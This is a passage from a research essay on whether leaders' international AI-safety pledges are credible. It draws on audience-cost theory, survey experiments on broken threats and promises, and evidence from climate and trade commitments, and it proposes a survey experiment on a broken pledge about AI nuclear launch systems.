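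These refusals are a little puzzling if leaders lose nothing by signing vague declarations. The most likely explanation is that a leader whose supporters dislike international regulation loses some of their goodwill as soon as she signs, whether or not she later keeps her word. This is a sunk cost rather than an audience cost, and it deters both sincere and insincere leaders.

The United States was blunter at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led its delegation, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration relies on voluntary cooperation to spread the benefits of AI, and a government could neglect it for years without doing anything a newspaper would report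 as a broken promise.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, days after Xi left Washington, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. It provides for voluntary standards with independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-member board to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord has four layers of controls and leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

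The accord now has deadlines, which most of the international pledges lack. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. From 1 January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is.

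The accord is a weak example of an international commitment because the companies made their promises to the president and no foreign government was a party. If a company doesn't hire an auditor, it is the company, not Trump, that has broken its word, although voters may blame him for trusting it. The accord would matter more to China if the US government presented it as proof that it has the American AI industry under control.

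The public can also see much less of the government's own part. In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for federal review of the most advanced models. In September, a coalition of advocates was still asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Citizens who have not read it cannot tell whether officials are following it.

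### Why leaders choose vague words

Trump and Xi have made more exact commitments on trade than on AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that at their earlier meetings that year they agreed on a framework for US$30 billion of tariff reductions and extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, while on AI they agreed to improve communication about risks. A consultant Ng interviewed thought farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip export controls.

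Leaders are often vague to keep their options open, as Reiter's thesis would suggest. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) studied how American presidents behaved in crises and concluded that they usually avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously. A president who has left room for interpretation can retreat without openly contradicting herself. This is awkward for the theory of audience costs, since it suggests that leaders deliberately avoid the clear commitments that are supposed to make them believable.

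In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein, warning Iraq not to use chemical or biological weapons, destroy Kuwait's oil fields or support terrorism. If it did, "the American people would demand the strongest possible response", and Iraq would pay "a terrible price". His Secretary of State, James Baker, later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Bush had privately decided not to use them.

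Iraq did not use chemical weapons, but it set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. The United States was already bombing Iraq and did not retaliate for the fires in any exceptional way. Bush's approval rating reached 89 per cent a few weeks later. Winning the war explains most of that, but the wording of his threat also helped, because nobody could say exactly what he had failed to do.

Even vague words can constrain a leader. Sagan (2000), in *The Commitment Trap*, argued that hints of nuclear retaliation could pressure a president to follow through if they failed to deter an attack. Citizens may take a vague statement as a definite promise. If so, a leader who speaks vaguely about keeping AI under human control could face some penalty after a conspicuous failure, whatever the words strictly meant.

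Governments have sometimes made weak wording a condition of joining a climate agreement. In the last hours of the 2015 Paris climate conference, American negotiators found that the draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They insisted on "should", because a binding target might have needed the approval of a hostile Senate. The Obama administration intended to cut emissions either way, so the softer verb was poor evidence of insincerity.

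Governments can also share a climate target while disagreeing about what it means. Rogelj, Geden and colleagues (2021), in *Net-zero emissions targets are vague*, pointed out that governments differed over which gases their targets covered and how far they would rely on removing or offsetting emissions, so two countries could both promise "net zero" and plan different things. "Human control" of AI has the same weakness. Scientists can at least measure emissions once governments have agreed what to count, but no comparable measure of human control exists.

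Voters do not seem to punish vagueness much. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling 2009) reports survey experiments in which ambiguous positions did not repel American voters and sometimes attracted them. People tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them. The experiments were about candidates' domestic positions, so they are only indirect evidence about AI declarations. But if voters react similarly, a precise leader gains little at home and gives her critics a standard to use against her.

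An honest government may also not know what to promise. Ministers in Seoul could not have written a reliable threshold for dangerous capabilities, because scientists had not agreed on how to measure them.

### Scoring compliance

Independent monitors could in principle check whether leaders keep their AI pledges, which voters lack the time and expertise to do. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades how well the G7's members, all rich democracies, carry out selected summit commitments, including some on AI. A country gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. The group averages these grades and can convert them to percentages, so that an average of +0.5 becomes 75 per cent. Over the decades, members have averaged roughly 75 per cent overall.

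The score is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends heavily on what governments chose to promise. A country that promised to support AI safety research can earn full marks with a modest grant, while one that passed a promised law a year late may get a worse grade despite having done more. The grades are therefore better evidence that governments do something about their commitments than that the commitments restrain them. China is not a G7 member, so the grades also leave out relations with it, where credibility probably matters most.

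Companies' promises have had closer scrutiny. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration, using only what the companies disclosed publicly. The average score was about half the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

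A company with a zero here may still have guarded its models and had good reasons to keep its defences secret. Outsiders cannot tell a company with excellent secret defences from one with none, and the same is true of governments.

### Breaches that only spies or inspectors could find

The public can tell without access to classified information that a summit did not take place, that a company has not named an auditor, or that a promised bill has never reached the legislature, as with Britain's AI law. These failures are visible because the promise concerned a public event with a date. A rival government can usually tolerate them. Beijing, for example, would lose little if a dialogue scheduled for November took place in January.

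Most of the conduct that would alarm a rival is hard for voters to see, such as automating a nuclear command system, hiding a military accident or training a dangerous model in a secret facility. If voters had a 5 per cent chance of learning about such a breach, the penalty would have to be at least 20 times the leader's gain to deter her. Voters would almost certainly notice a missed public deadline, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough.

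Intelligence agencies may discover some hidden breaches, but a discovery does the leader no political harm at home until voters hear of it and believe it. A rival that publishes its evidence may expose the agent or the intercepted cable that supplied it. Voters may also learn of a breach through leaks or legislative inquiries. These are more likely to work where journalists and legislators can operate independently, and even there they may take years.

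Governments can narrow the gap by pairing promises about hidden conduct with promises of visible steps. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 is a useful precedent. Their memorandum specified the cable route and the teleprinters at each end, and the line was working by the end of August. Operators then tested it every hour. The United States and China could similarly name the offices that run the AI channel, announce its opening date and report each year that the test messages had got through. These steps would not prove that either side would report a serious accident, but the public could at least see whether the channel existed.

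## Experiments on leaders who break threats and promises of restraint

Researchers can't easily tell from past cases how much popularity a president loses when voters learn that she has broken a promise to another country, because leaders choose which commitments to make.

Kenneth Schultz explained in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) why the penalty for empty threats is hard to measure from historical cases. Leaders who expect voters to punish an empty threat heavily will avoid making one, so the empty threats on record come mostly from leaders who expected little punishment. Suppose 100 leaders are tempted to bluff. Ninety would lose 20 points of approval if the bluff failed, and ten would lose 2. If only those ten bluff, a historian who studies every failed bluff will estimate the penalty at 2 points, although the average for all 100 leaders is about 18.

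Opponents' behavior adds to the distortion. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) point out in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* that a country is more likely to make concessions before a crisis starts if its rival would face large audience costs for backing down. The cases with the largest audience costs may therefore never become crises.

A history of broken AI pledges would have the same selection problem. Leaders whose voters would mind a breach have the strongest reason to promise only vague "guardrails", or to keep a precise promise once they have made it, so most recorded breaches would be ones that few people minded.

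Selection cannot explain all the missing evidence, though. If fear of voters kept leaders to their word, they and their advisers should sometimes mention it in private, even when no punishment followed. Snyder and Borghard looked for signs of the mechanism in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, instead estimated audience costs from the behaviour of states. Roughly, a government that keeps fighting when giving in would otherwise do it little harm acts as if backing down carried a high audience cost. The accuracy of such estimates depends on the model of how governments decide.

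Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which leader breaks a commitment. The drawback is that the leader and the crisis are usually imaginary.

### An empty threat

Michael Tomz ran the best-known experiment of this kind and reported it in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In his first survey, 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied the attacker's type of government, motive and strength, and what was at stake for the United States, so that the results would not depend on one crisis.

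Some respondents read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, then sent none when it did. Respondents then rated how the president had handled the situation. American troops stayed home in both versions, so any difference in the ratings came from what the president had said beforehand. Ratings were 16 percentage points worse for the president who made the empty threat.

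In other versions, the president displayed force or used a limited amount of it before backing down. The penalty grew with the level of escalation, as Fearon's model assumes. It is unclear what would count as escalation for an AI pledge. Repeating the promise at successive summits might raise the penalty, but voters would still have heard only words, not seen an action such as sending warships.

Tomz also found that politically active citizens reacted especially strongly, which should worry a leader more than the same reaction from people who never vote. When he asked those who disapproved to explain why, 72 per cent objected to the president "saying one thing and doing another", or 61 per cent excluding those who thought the president had incompetently misread the situation, according to *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015). Most were concerned about the country's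 reputation for resolve, and a minority simply valued honesty.

People are not always good at explaining their own reactions, but the research that Duck of Minerva described included a placebo test of the reputation explanation. Some Americans read the usual story about a US president, while others read about the leader of a named foreign country. Americans disapproved of empty threats by foreign leaders too, which they should not have done if people punish such threats because they harm their own country's reputation. The penalty was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because respondents also thought less of foreign leaders who had stayed out from the start.

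So at least part of the disapproval seems to be a judgement of the leader rather than a worry about the nation's standing. Voters could judge a president who breaks an AI pledge the same way, even if they don't know or care whether the Chinese government will believe the next one.

### Broken words and belligerent words

Only one of Tomz's two presidents broke her word, but she was also the only one who had threatened war, which some people dislike whatever happens afterwards. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, therefore distinguished an inconsistency cost, which is disapproval of the gap between a leader's words and deeds, from a belligerence cost, which is disapproval of the threat itself. To separate the two, they included a president who is belligerent but consistent because she threatens force and then uses it.

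Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs depends on who the leader's supporters are. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) made a related criticism in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs*, arguing that the stories in earlier surveys did not separate several kinds of disapproval, including disapproval of incompetence.

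Only the inconsistency cost carries over to a promise of restraint. A president who promises to keep AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons has threatened nobody, so there is no belligerence to punish when she speaks. If she later breaks the promise, voters may well find the new policy belligerent, but they would have disliked it without any promise, so this is not part of the audience cost. To the extent that Tomz's 16 points include a belligerence cost, they overstate what a leader would lose by breaking an AI pledge. (Trade agreements raise a similar question, and Chaudoin, in *Promises or policies*, tried to separate dislike of a broken agreement from dislike of the trade policy itself.)

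### Breaking a promise to stay out

Leaders do sometimes back in, meaning that they promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. In late April, after the war had begun, he wrote to a Maryland politician that he had no purpose to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". By the end of June he was planning an attack on Southern forces at Manassas, in Virginia. An AI declaration could plausibly contain a similar qualification.

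Levy and colleagues tested how voters react to this kind of reversal. Between June and August 2014, they recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used Tomz's scenario of one country invading another, but this time a president who had promised to stay out could send troops after all. In two of the six groups, the president changed course after receiving new information, and military experts agreed with the change. The table gives the share of each group that approved of how the president handled the situation.

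| What the president said | What the president did | Reason for changing course | Respondents | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | None needed | 369 | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | None given | 372 | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 370 | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | None needed | 365 | 53% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | None given | 372 | 29% |
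| Would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 378 | 65% |

Levy and colleagues isolated the effect of breaking one's word by comparing presidents who took the same action. Among those who stayed out, the president who had threatened to fight lost 22 points. Among those who sent troops, the president who had promised to stay out lost 12 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 19). Voters punished both kinds of inconsistency, but they punished the president who broke a promise to stay out considerably less.

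#### Why backing in costs less

The belligerence cost may explain part of the difference. Suppose a president loses the same number of points for breaking her word in either direction, and loses some further number for threatening war, whether or not she carries out the threat. A president who backs out loses points for both, while the one who stayed out as promised loses none, so the two costs add up to 22. A president who backs in loses points only for inconsistency, but the president she is compared with had threatened war, so the gap of 12 is the inconsistency cost minus the belligerence cost. The inconsistency cost is then 17 points and the belligerence cost is 5.

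Levy and colleagues did not make this calculation, and its simple assumption may be wrong. But it shows that these figures could arise even if voters cared just as much about a broken promise of restraint as about a broken threat.

Levy and colleagues gave other explanations. Respondents who read no reason for the president's change of course were 8 percentage points more likely to assume she had received new information when she went to war after promising to stay out than when she backed out of a threat. Perhaps people assume that a president would go to war only after learning something important, and so forgive her before she gives a reason.

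They also suspected that people hear a promise to stay out as a promise to stay out "at this time". The threat in the story specified its trigger, a continued attack, but the promise had no such terms. If this is right, the wording of a promise affects the penalty even when everyone knows what the president did. A pledge that the United States "does not intend" to automate its nuclear forces would probably sound like a description of current policy, while a pledge that it "will never" do so would be harder to explain away.

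The reasons people gave for disapproving also differed. The share who thought the president incompetent rose by more than 30 points when she backed out, but by only 8 when she backed in. Backing in barely changed views on whether she had hurt America's reputation. Yet in both cases the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises rose by more than 30 points. Respondents evidently understood that breaking a promise of restraint damages a country's credibility, but they held it against the president less than backing out of a threat.

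#### A good excuse

When the president cited new information, the penalty for backing in fell from 12 points to 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Her approval was 51 per cent, the same as for the president who kept the promise. A president who backed out with the same excuse did better than one who had never made a threat. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and the agreement of military experts separately. Each reduced the penalty for inconsistency, though intelligence had a slightly larger effect.

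This is a problem for AI pledges because leaders could easily find excuses to break them. A president who wanted to give an AI system more control over weapons could say that secret intelligence showed China doing the same. Voters could not check the claim, and the officials who could would mostly work for her. The experiment probably overstates how much the excuse helps, because respondents were told as fact that the information had arrived, while in real life the opposition would ask to see it. But even an excuse that voters only half believed might remove much of a 12-point penalty.

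#### What the comparison leaves out

No group in the table read about a president who said nothing. This gap matters for judging a pledge, because the alternative to promising restraint is usually silence, not a threat. If people give a president credit for carrying out a threat, backing in looks worse next to a carried-out threat than it would next to silence. If they resent the threat, as in the calculation above, backing in looks better than it would next to silence. Levy and colleagues acknowledged that silence might produce a different response.

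They also described the promise in their story as directed at the American public at least as much as at any foreign country. Americans benefit directly when their president keeps them out of a war, but a voter may see a promise to China about AI mainly as a favour to a rival. Some of the 12 points may therefore reflect anger at a leader for misleading her own people, and breaking a promise to a foreign government might not provoke that anger.

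### The replication that found no penalty

In *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), Quek ran an experiment with a similar design and also found that citizens punish a leader for violating a commitment to peace. For a few years, the evidence on promises of restraint was consistent.

For *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment of Levy and colleagues in July and August 2021. They again found a penalty for backing out of a threat, but respondents supported a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out no less than one who behaved consistently. Takei and Paolino suggested that either scholars have overstated the importance of inconsistency or the penalty for it depends on the period and the context.

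Context could easily have affected the results. In the summer of 2014, President Obama was sending forces back to Iraq after having withdrawn them. During the second survey, Kabul fell to the Taliban as Americans watched a twenty-year war end. But a general change in attitudes to war is not enough to explain the difference between the surveys. If Americans had become more willing to use force, they should have approved more of every president who used it, and the gap in approval between the president who had threatened to use force and the one who had promised not to would have stayed the same.

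Respondents' assumptions about new information would explain more. Levy and colleagues had already found that the penalty nearly vanished when the president gave a reason. If more people in 2021 assumed the president had a reason, the penalty would have vanished without anyone caring less about honesty. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by telling some respondents that nothing had changed since the president made the promise.

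The results may also differ by chance. With groups of about 370 people, like those in the 2014 experiment, a true penalty of 6 points would be statistically significant less than four times in ten, so it could produce a clear result in one survey and nothing in the next. The original sample was also unusually young, with 86 per cent under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. However, Levy and colleagues found similar results for men and women, and for people with different levels of education.

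Based on the three experiments, breaking a promise of restraint more likely than not carries a small average penalty, probably below 12 points. There is much less reason to expect a penalty in any particular case. The penalty for backing out of a threat appeared again in the replication, so a rival has more reason to believe that an American president would suffer for an empty threat than for a broken promise of restraint.

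### From disapproval to a political loss

Researchers in these experiments randomly assign whether the leader breaks a promise, so they can be fairly sure that the broken promise caused the fall in approval. Determining how much that fall would harm a real leader is much harder.

Everyone in the experiment learns of the breach. If a real public has only a 15 per cent chance of finding out, as in the earlier example of a hidden AI accident, a 12-point penalty becomes an expected loss of 1.8 points.

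The survey question is also narrow, because Levy and colleagues, like Tomz, asked only about the president's handling of one situation. A voter can think that a president handled a crisis badly and still support her because of the economy or because he dislikes the other party. Croco, Hanmer and McDonald took up this problem in *At What Cost? Reexamining Audience Costs in Realistic Settings* (2021), and Takei and colleagues followed them in asking separately about the leader's handling of the situation and general approval of the leader. If a quarter of the people who disapprove of the handling also turned against the president in general, the expected loss would fall from 1.8 points to less than half a point.

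These experiments usually use an imaginary president with no name or record, who might be easier to punish than a politician people already love or hate. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect*, tested this with Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Respondents punished named presidents too, and did not divide along party lines, which supports the theory more than one might expect in such a polarised country. Justifications again reduced the audience cost.

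The surveys may understate the penalty. Levy and colleagues avoided phrases like "backed down" so as not to prejudice respondents, but an opposition party would use much harsher phrases, and use them repeatedly. A survey also cannot reproduce the slow damage of a scandal in which new documents keep appearing. A president facing a congressional inquiry over a breach might lose time and allies even if her approval rating hardly moved.

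Voters' answers to survey questions may also differ from how they vote. In *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost*, Ashworth and Ramsay argue that how voters reward and punish leaders need not directly match their preferences about war and peace. A voter might be glad that her country broke a promise and still vote against the leader to deter future leaders from breaking theirs. Another might disapprove but see no point in punishing a leader who is otherwise good at the job. A question about approval does not distinguish between these voters.

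Even a perfect measure of lost approval would not show whether the loss outweighs what a leader gains from a breach. A president in her last term may accept a 12-point drop for something she considers vital to national security. Sawada and colleagues judge the evidence that audience costs exist to be stronger than the evidence that they are typically large enough to make a leader keep her word. They cite the work of Croco, Hanmer and McDonald as one reason for caution, and refer readers to Hiroyuki Hoshiro's review of the field, *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory* (2026).

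The experiments are more useful for comparing kinds of promises than for predicting how much approval a leader would lose by breaking any one of them. Any bias that inflates or shrinks the survey effects probably affects broken threats and broken assurances to a similar degree. The results therefore reasonably support the conclusions that leaders lose less approval for breaking an assurance than for breaking a threat, and that a plausible excuse helps a great deal. They don't establish that a president who breaks an AI pledge would lose 12 points.

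### An experiment on a broken AI pledge

None of these experiments involves a promise about AI. The design that Levy and colleagues used would need only modest changes to test one.

Respondents could read about a future US president and a system that lets AI order a nuclear launch if an attack has killed the country's leaders. Half would read that the president has publicly promised China that the United States will never build such a system, and the other half that she has said nothing about it. The president then does one of four things, which gives eight groups.

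| What happens next | What the gap between promise and silence would measure |
|---|---|
| The president does not build the system | Whether voters reward her for keeping a promise |
| She builds it and gives no reason | The basic audience cost |
| She builds it, citing intelligence that China has built one | How much of the cost an excuse removes |
| She builds it, and China then makes a major concession | Whether voters forgive a breach that pays off |

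The survey has to include the president who made no promise, because otherwise it would count horror at an automated launch system as an audience cost. Within each row of the table, the policy and the news are the same and only the promise differs. The last row would test Patell and Guest's doubts about American voters.

The experiment would need about 270 people in each of its eight groups, or roughly 2,200 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 12-point difference between two groups. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, it would need about 1,570 per group, or more than 12,500 in total. Planning for a large effect would be unwise after the failed replication.

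The same design would be worth running with a less dramatic promise, such as a promise to warn China about serious AI accidents. Few uses of AI would alarm voters more than nuclear launch, so voters who punish a president for breaking a promise about it might not punish her for failing to report an accident. The researcher could also vary who receives the promise. If Americans punished a president for breaking her word to them or to Japan, but not for breaking it to China, the penalty would do little to reassure China.

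Respondents should rate the president's handling of the matter and her overall performance, say how they would vote, and answer the same questions again a few weeks later. Finally, some respondents should read wording like that in the pledges leaders actually sign. The president would have affirmed "the need to maintain human control" instead of saying "will never build such a system". After rating her, these respondents could say whether they thought she had broken a promise.

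## What climate and trade commitments show about broken pledges

Promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions resemble AI pledges more than threats of war do. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target, announces it publicly and faces no legal or economic penalty for missing it. Because nobody makes a threat, voters who object to a missed target cannot be reacting to belligerence, as they could in the experiments on military crises. But a government that misses its target also pollutes more than it promised, and voters may dislike the pollution far more than the broken promise.

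### The promise and the policy

For *Do Pledges Bind?* (2024), Casler, Clark and Zucker asked 1,232 American adults in April 2022 to imagine that the United States had promised in 2025 to cut its emissions by 65 per cent within ten years. A President Smith, elected after the promise, then adopted policies that independent monitors said would either meet the target or prevent the country from meeting it. Respondents also read whether other big emitters, such as China and Europe, would meet their own targets. The table gives average approval of how the president handled the situation, with the five possible answers scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

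| | Other countries meet their targets | Other countries miss their targets |
|---|---|---|
| United States meets its target | 0.741 | 0.724 |
| United States misses its target | 0.251 | 0.305 |

Missing the target lowered President Smith's rating by 0.45 on average, or almost two steps on the five-point scale. Much of that drop must reflect the weaker climate policy rather than the broken promise. Because Smith had inherited the pledge, the result still offers some reassurance to anyone who worries that a new president could disown her predecessor's AI promises, but less than the size of the drop suggests. The sample also leaned heavily towards people who care about climate change, with about half Democrats and only 15 per cent Republicans. With a party balance closer to that of the country, the drop would have been roughly 0.4.

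The penalty was somewhat smaller when other countries also missed their targets (0.42 instead of 0.49), and almost all of this difference came from independents. A rival's breach was therefore a weak excuse, though it would probably be a better one for AI, where a rival that breaks its word might gain a military advantage. Leaders could respond by making their pledges conditional on what others do, but conditional pledges may impress foreigners less. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) found in experiments in ten countries that only unconditional pledges increased public support for ambitious climate policy abroad.

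In April 2024, Casler and colleagues tried to separate the effect of keeping the promise from the effect of the policy itself. All 2,010 respondents read that the United States had promised to halve its emissions by 2030 and that President Smith had since increased support for electric vehicles, wind turbines, solar panels and other renewable energy. Half of them also read that, according to independent monitors, these policies made the country much more likely to reach its goal. This extra sentence raised approval by 0.037, about a twelfth of the earlier gap.

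The 0.037 figure could be too low, because nobody in the comparison group read that the president would miss the target. If those respondents thought success and failure equally likely, the full difference between keeping and breaking the promise might be about twice as large, or 0.07. The figure could also be too high. Readers learned from the extra sentence that the policies work, which would please someone who worries about the climate and doesn't care about promises. No respondents read about a president whose country had promised nothing, so the experiment cannot measure an audience cost exactly. Even so, 0.037 is probably much closer to the truth than 0.45.

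### Votes

Casler and colleagues also looked for an effect on votes. In late 2022 they showed 2,013 Americans ten pairs of imaginary candidates for the 2028 presidential election. Each candidate had a random mix of twelve characteristics, including party, age and positions on tax, health care and immigration. Some candidates would meet the American pledge under the Paris Agreement, to avert the worst effects of climate change, and others would miss it, to keep fossil fuel energy cheap.

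Candidates who accepted the pledge were chosen 53 per cent of the time, and those who rejected it 47 per cent. Only one policy position, cutting taxes solely for people with high incomes, lost a candidate more support than rejecting the pledge. A six-point difference would decide most presidential elections, but this one came from Democrats, and the wording again combined the promise with a climate policy and an energy price.

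Party loyalty also protected candidates when they faced the other party. Democrats chose the Democrat 67 per cent of the time in such contests, and 60 per cent of the time if that candidate rejected the pledge. Rejecting it did more harm in contests between two Democrats, where it lowered a candidate's support by 14 points. A Democratic president who abandoned a climate target would therefore be most vulnerable in a primary, which a second-term president does not face.

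Republicans chose the candidate who rejected the pledge 51 per cent of the time. Yet in the first President Smith experiment, Republicans' approval fell by about 0.13 when she missed the target. Casler and colleagues suggest that framing explains the difference, since the candidates offered cheap energy in exchange for breaking the pledge and President Smith offered nothing. Choosing a candidate also means weighing the pledge against tax, immigration and other issues. The approval estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only 188 Republicans, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.25. If a poll found that a president's own supporters objected to a broken AI pledge, a rival government should be cautious about expecting them to vote against her.

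### How the size of a pledge changes opinion

Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, isolated the effect of the promise more directly by varying it while keeping the policies the same. In late 2018 they told some Americans to imagine that the government had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent, and told others to imagine that it had refused to do either. Everyone then compared the same three policies: doing nothing, cutting emissions by 10 per cent at a cost of $10 a month per household, and cutting them by 25 per cent at a cost of $32 a month. A later group read about a pledge of 10 or 30 per cent. The table shows the percentage who preferred the first policy in each pair.

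| Pledged cut | 25% cut over no action | 25% cut over 10% cut | 10% cut over no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 64 | 36 | 74 |
| 10% | 76 | 28 | 84 |
| 25% | 78 | 65 | 75 |
| 30% | 69 | 57 | 71 |

A pledge to cut emissions by 25 per cent raised support for that cut by 14 points relative to inaction and by 29 points relative to a smaller cut. Support rose among both Republicans and Democrats, and the 14-point effect hardly changed when the cost rose to $128 a month. These are large effects for an unenforceable promise. They may be somewhat inflated, because respondents in the pledge group were told which policies would honour the pledge and which would violate it, and because a government's public refusal to join an agreement may persuade some people that the agreement is bad. Respondents were also choosing a policy rather than judging a leader who had already broken a pledge.

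The second row of the table suggests that modest AI pledges could weaken support for stronger policy. Fewer people wanted the 25 per cent cut when the government had promised a 10 per cent cut than when it had promised nothing. Tingley and Tomz explain that people use the pledge as a reference point, so a low target makes a weak policy look good enough. If voters treat AI declarations similarly, a promise to "support" an AI safety institute could make a small grant seem sufficient and reduce demand for compulsory testing.

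### Half-kept promises and foreign critics

A leader who keeps part of a promise seems to escape most of the disapproval for breaking it. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), asked 2,884 Americans about a government that had pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent. Only 17 per cent approved if it passed no new laws, compared with 64 per cent if it passed laws that cut emissions by 5 per cent and 73 per cent if it made the full cut. Some of the nine-point gap between the partial and full cuts must reflect a preference for larger cuts rather than disapproval of the broken pledge.

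Partial compliance would be at least as easy with AI. A government that had promised to test every advanced model before release could test only three, publish a report and say that the work was under way.

Foreign criticism can lower public approval of a government that only partly keeps its pledge. When respondents read that many countries had said the United States "should be ashamed of itself", approval of the 5 per cent cut fell from 64 to 42 per cent. Criticism made little difference if the government had done nothing or had kept its promise in full, presumably because people had already made up their minds. A government that expected criticism only for falling short would therefore gain about 30 points by complying fully rather than partly, instead of nine. However, an apology and a promise to do more reduced the loss of approval from 22 points to eight.

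Tingley and Tomz found that criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. This suggests that Americans might listen if China complained about a half-kept AI promise. But respondents in the experiment already knew how far emissions would fall, whereas Americans would have to rely on China's claim that a hidden AI accident had occurred.

Harsh criticism from abroad can also provoke a backlash. Efrat and Yair (2022), in *International rankings and public opinion*, studied how Israelis responded to the US government's ranking of other countries' efforts against human trafficking. A hypothetical fall from the top tier to the second had no effect, but a fall to the third reduced their support for fighting trafficking.

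### Voters with firm views on trade

In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization later ruled that the tariffs broke rules the United States had agreed to. An Ohio steelworker who wanted the tariffs had little reason to mind the breach, and a factory owner who bought steel would have been angry even without an agreement, because both cared much more about the policy than about whether it broke a promise.

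Chaudoin tested this idea with a survey experiment on trade, published in 2014. He found that people who already had a view on trade policy cared little whether a policy broke an agreement, while the broken promise mattered mainly to people without a firm opinion. An average penalty can therefore hide a large difference between the two groups. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of voters have no firm view, and that a breach lowers the leader's approval by 15 points among them but not at all among the rest. Her overall approval would fall by six points. In practice it would probably fall by less, since people without a firm view on an issue are also less likely to hear that a leader has broken a promise about it.

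This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Republican support for the 25 per cent cut over inaction was 19 points higher when the government had pledged it. But party is only a rough guide to how firmly people hold their views, and many Republicans in 2018 may have had no strong opinion about a particular set of emissions laws. Independents' responses in the President Smith experiment fit Chaudoin's result better. Only independents became clearly more critical of a missed target when other countries had met theirs, and Casler and colleagues think this may be because they have weaker prior beliefs about climate policy.

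Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003, after the European Union threatened to retaliate against American exports. Trade agreements let an injured country retaliate like this, so a leader can have a strong reason to keep a trade promise even if her voters want her to break it. Neither the Paris Agreement nor any of the AI declarations gives other countries a comparable remedy.

### When publicity backfires

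The designers of the Paris Agreement hoped that publicity would serve as enforcement. Governments publish their pledges, others review them, and voters can see who has fallen short. Melnick (2025) uses a game-theoretic model in *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* to show how this can fail.

Voters in the model do not know whether their leader is honest, meaning she wants what the median voter wants, or captured by an interest group such as the fossil fuel industry. She first makes an ambitious or a modest pledge, neither of which carries a penalty in itself, and an international organisation publishes an imperfect report of it. She then decides how much effort to make. Voters see roughly what she achieved and decide whether to re-elect her.

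Without pledges, voters would keep a leader whose results were better than the midpoint between what they expected from an honest leader and from a captured one. If they expected 2.5 and 1.5 respectively, they would require at least 2. An informative pledge would change that standard. With the values in one of Melnick's examples, a report that was twice as likely to come from an honest leader would lower the requirement to about 1.3, and one that was twice as likely to come from a captured leader would raise it to about 2.7.

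Captured leaders would therefore copy whatever honest leaders pledged. Honest leaders would then want to pledge something else to distinguish themselves, even if it understated what they intended to do, and captured leaders would copy that too. The copying stops only when both types make ambitious pledges equally often. Voters then learn nothing from a pledge, and leaders make the same effort as they would without the agreement. A better report of the pledge does not help, because the pledge itself contains no information.

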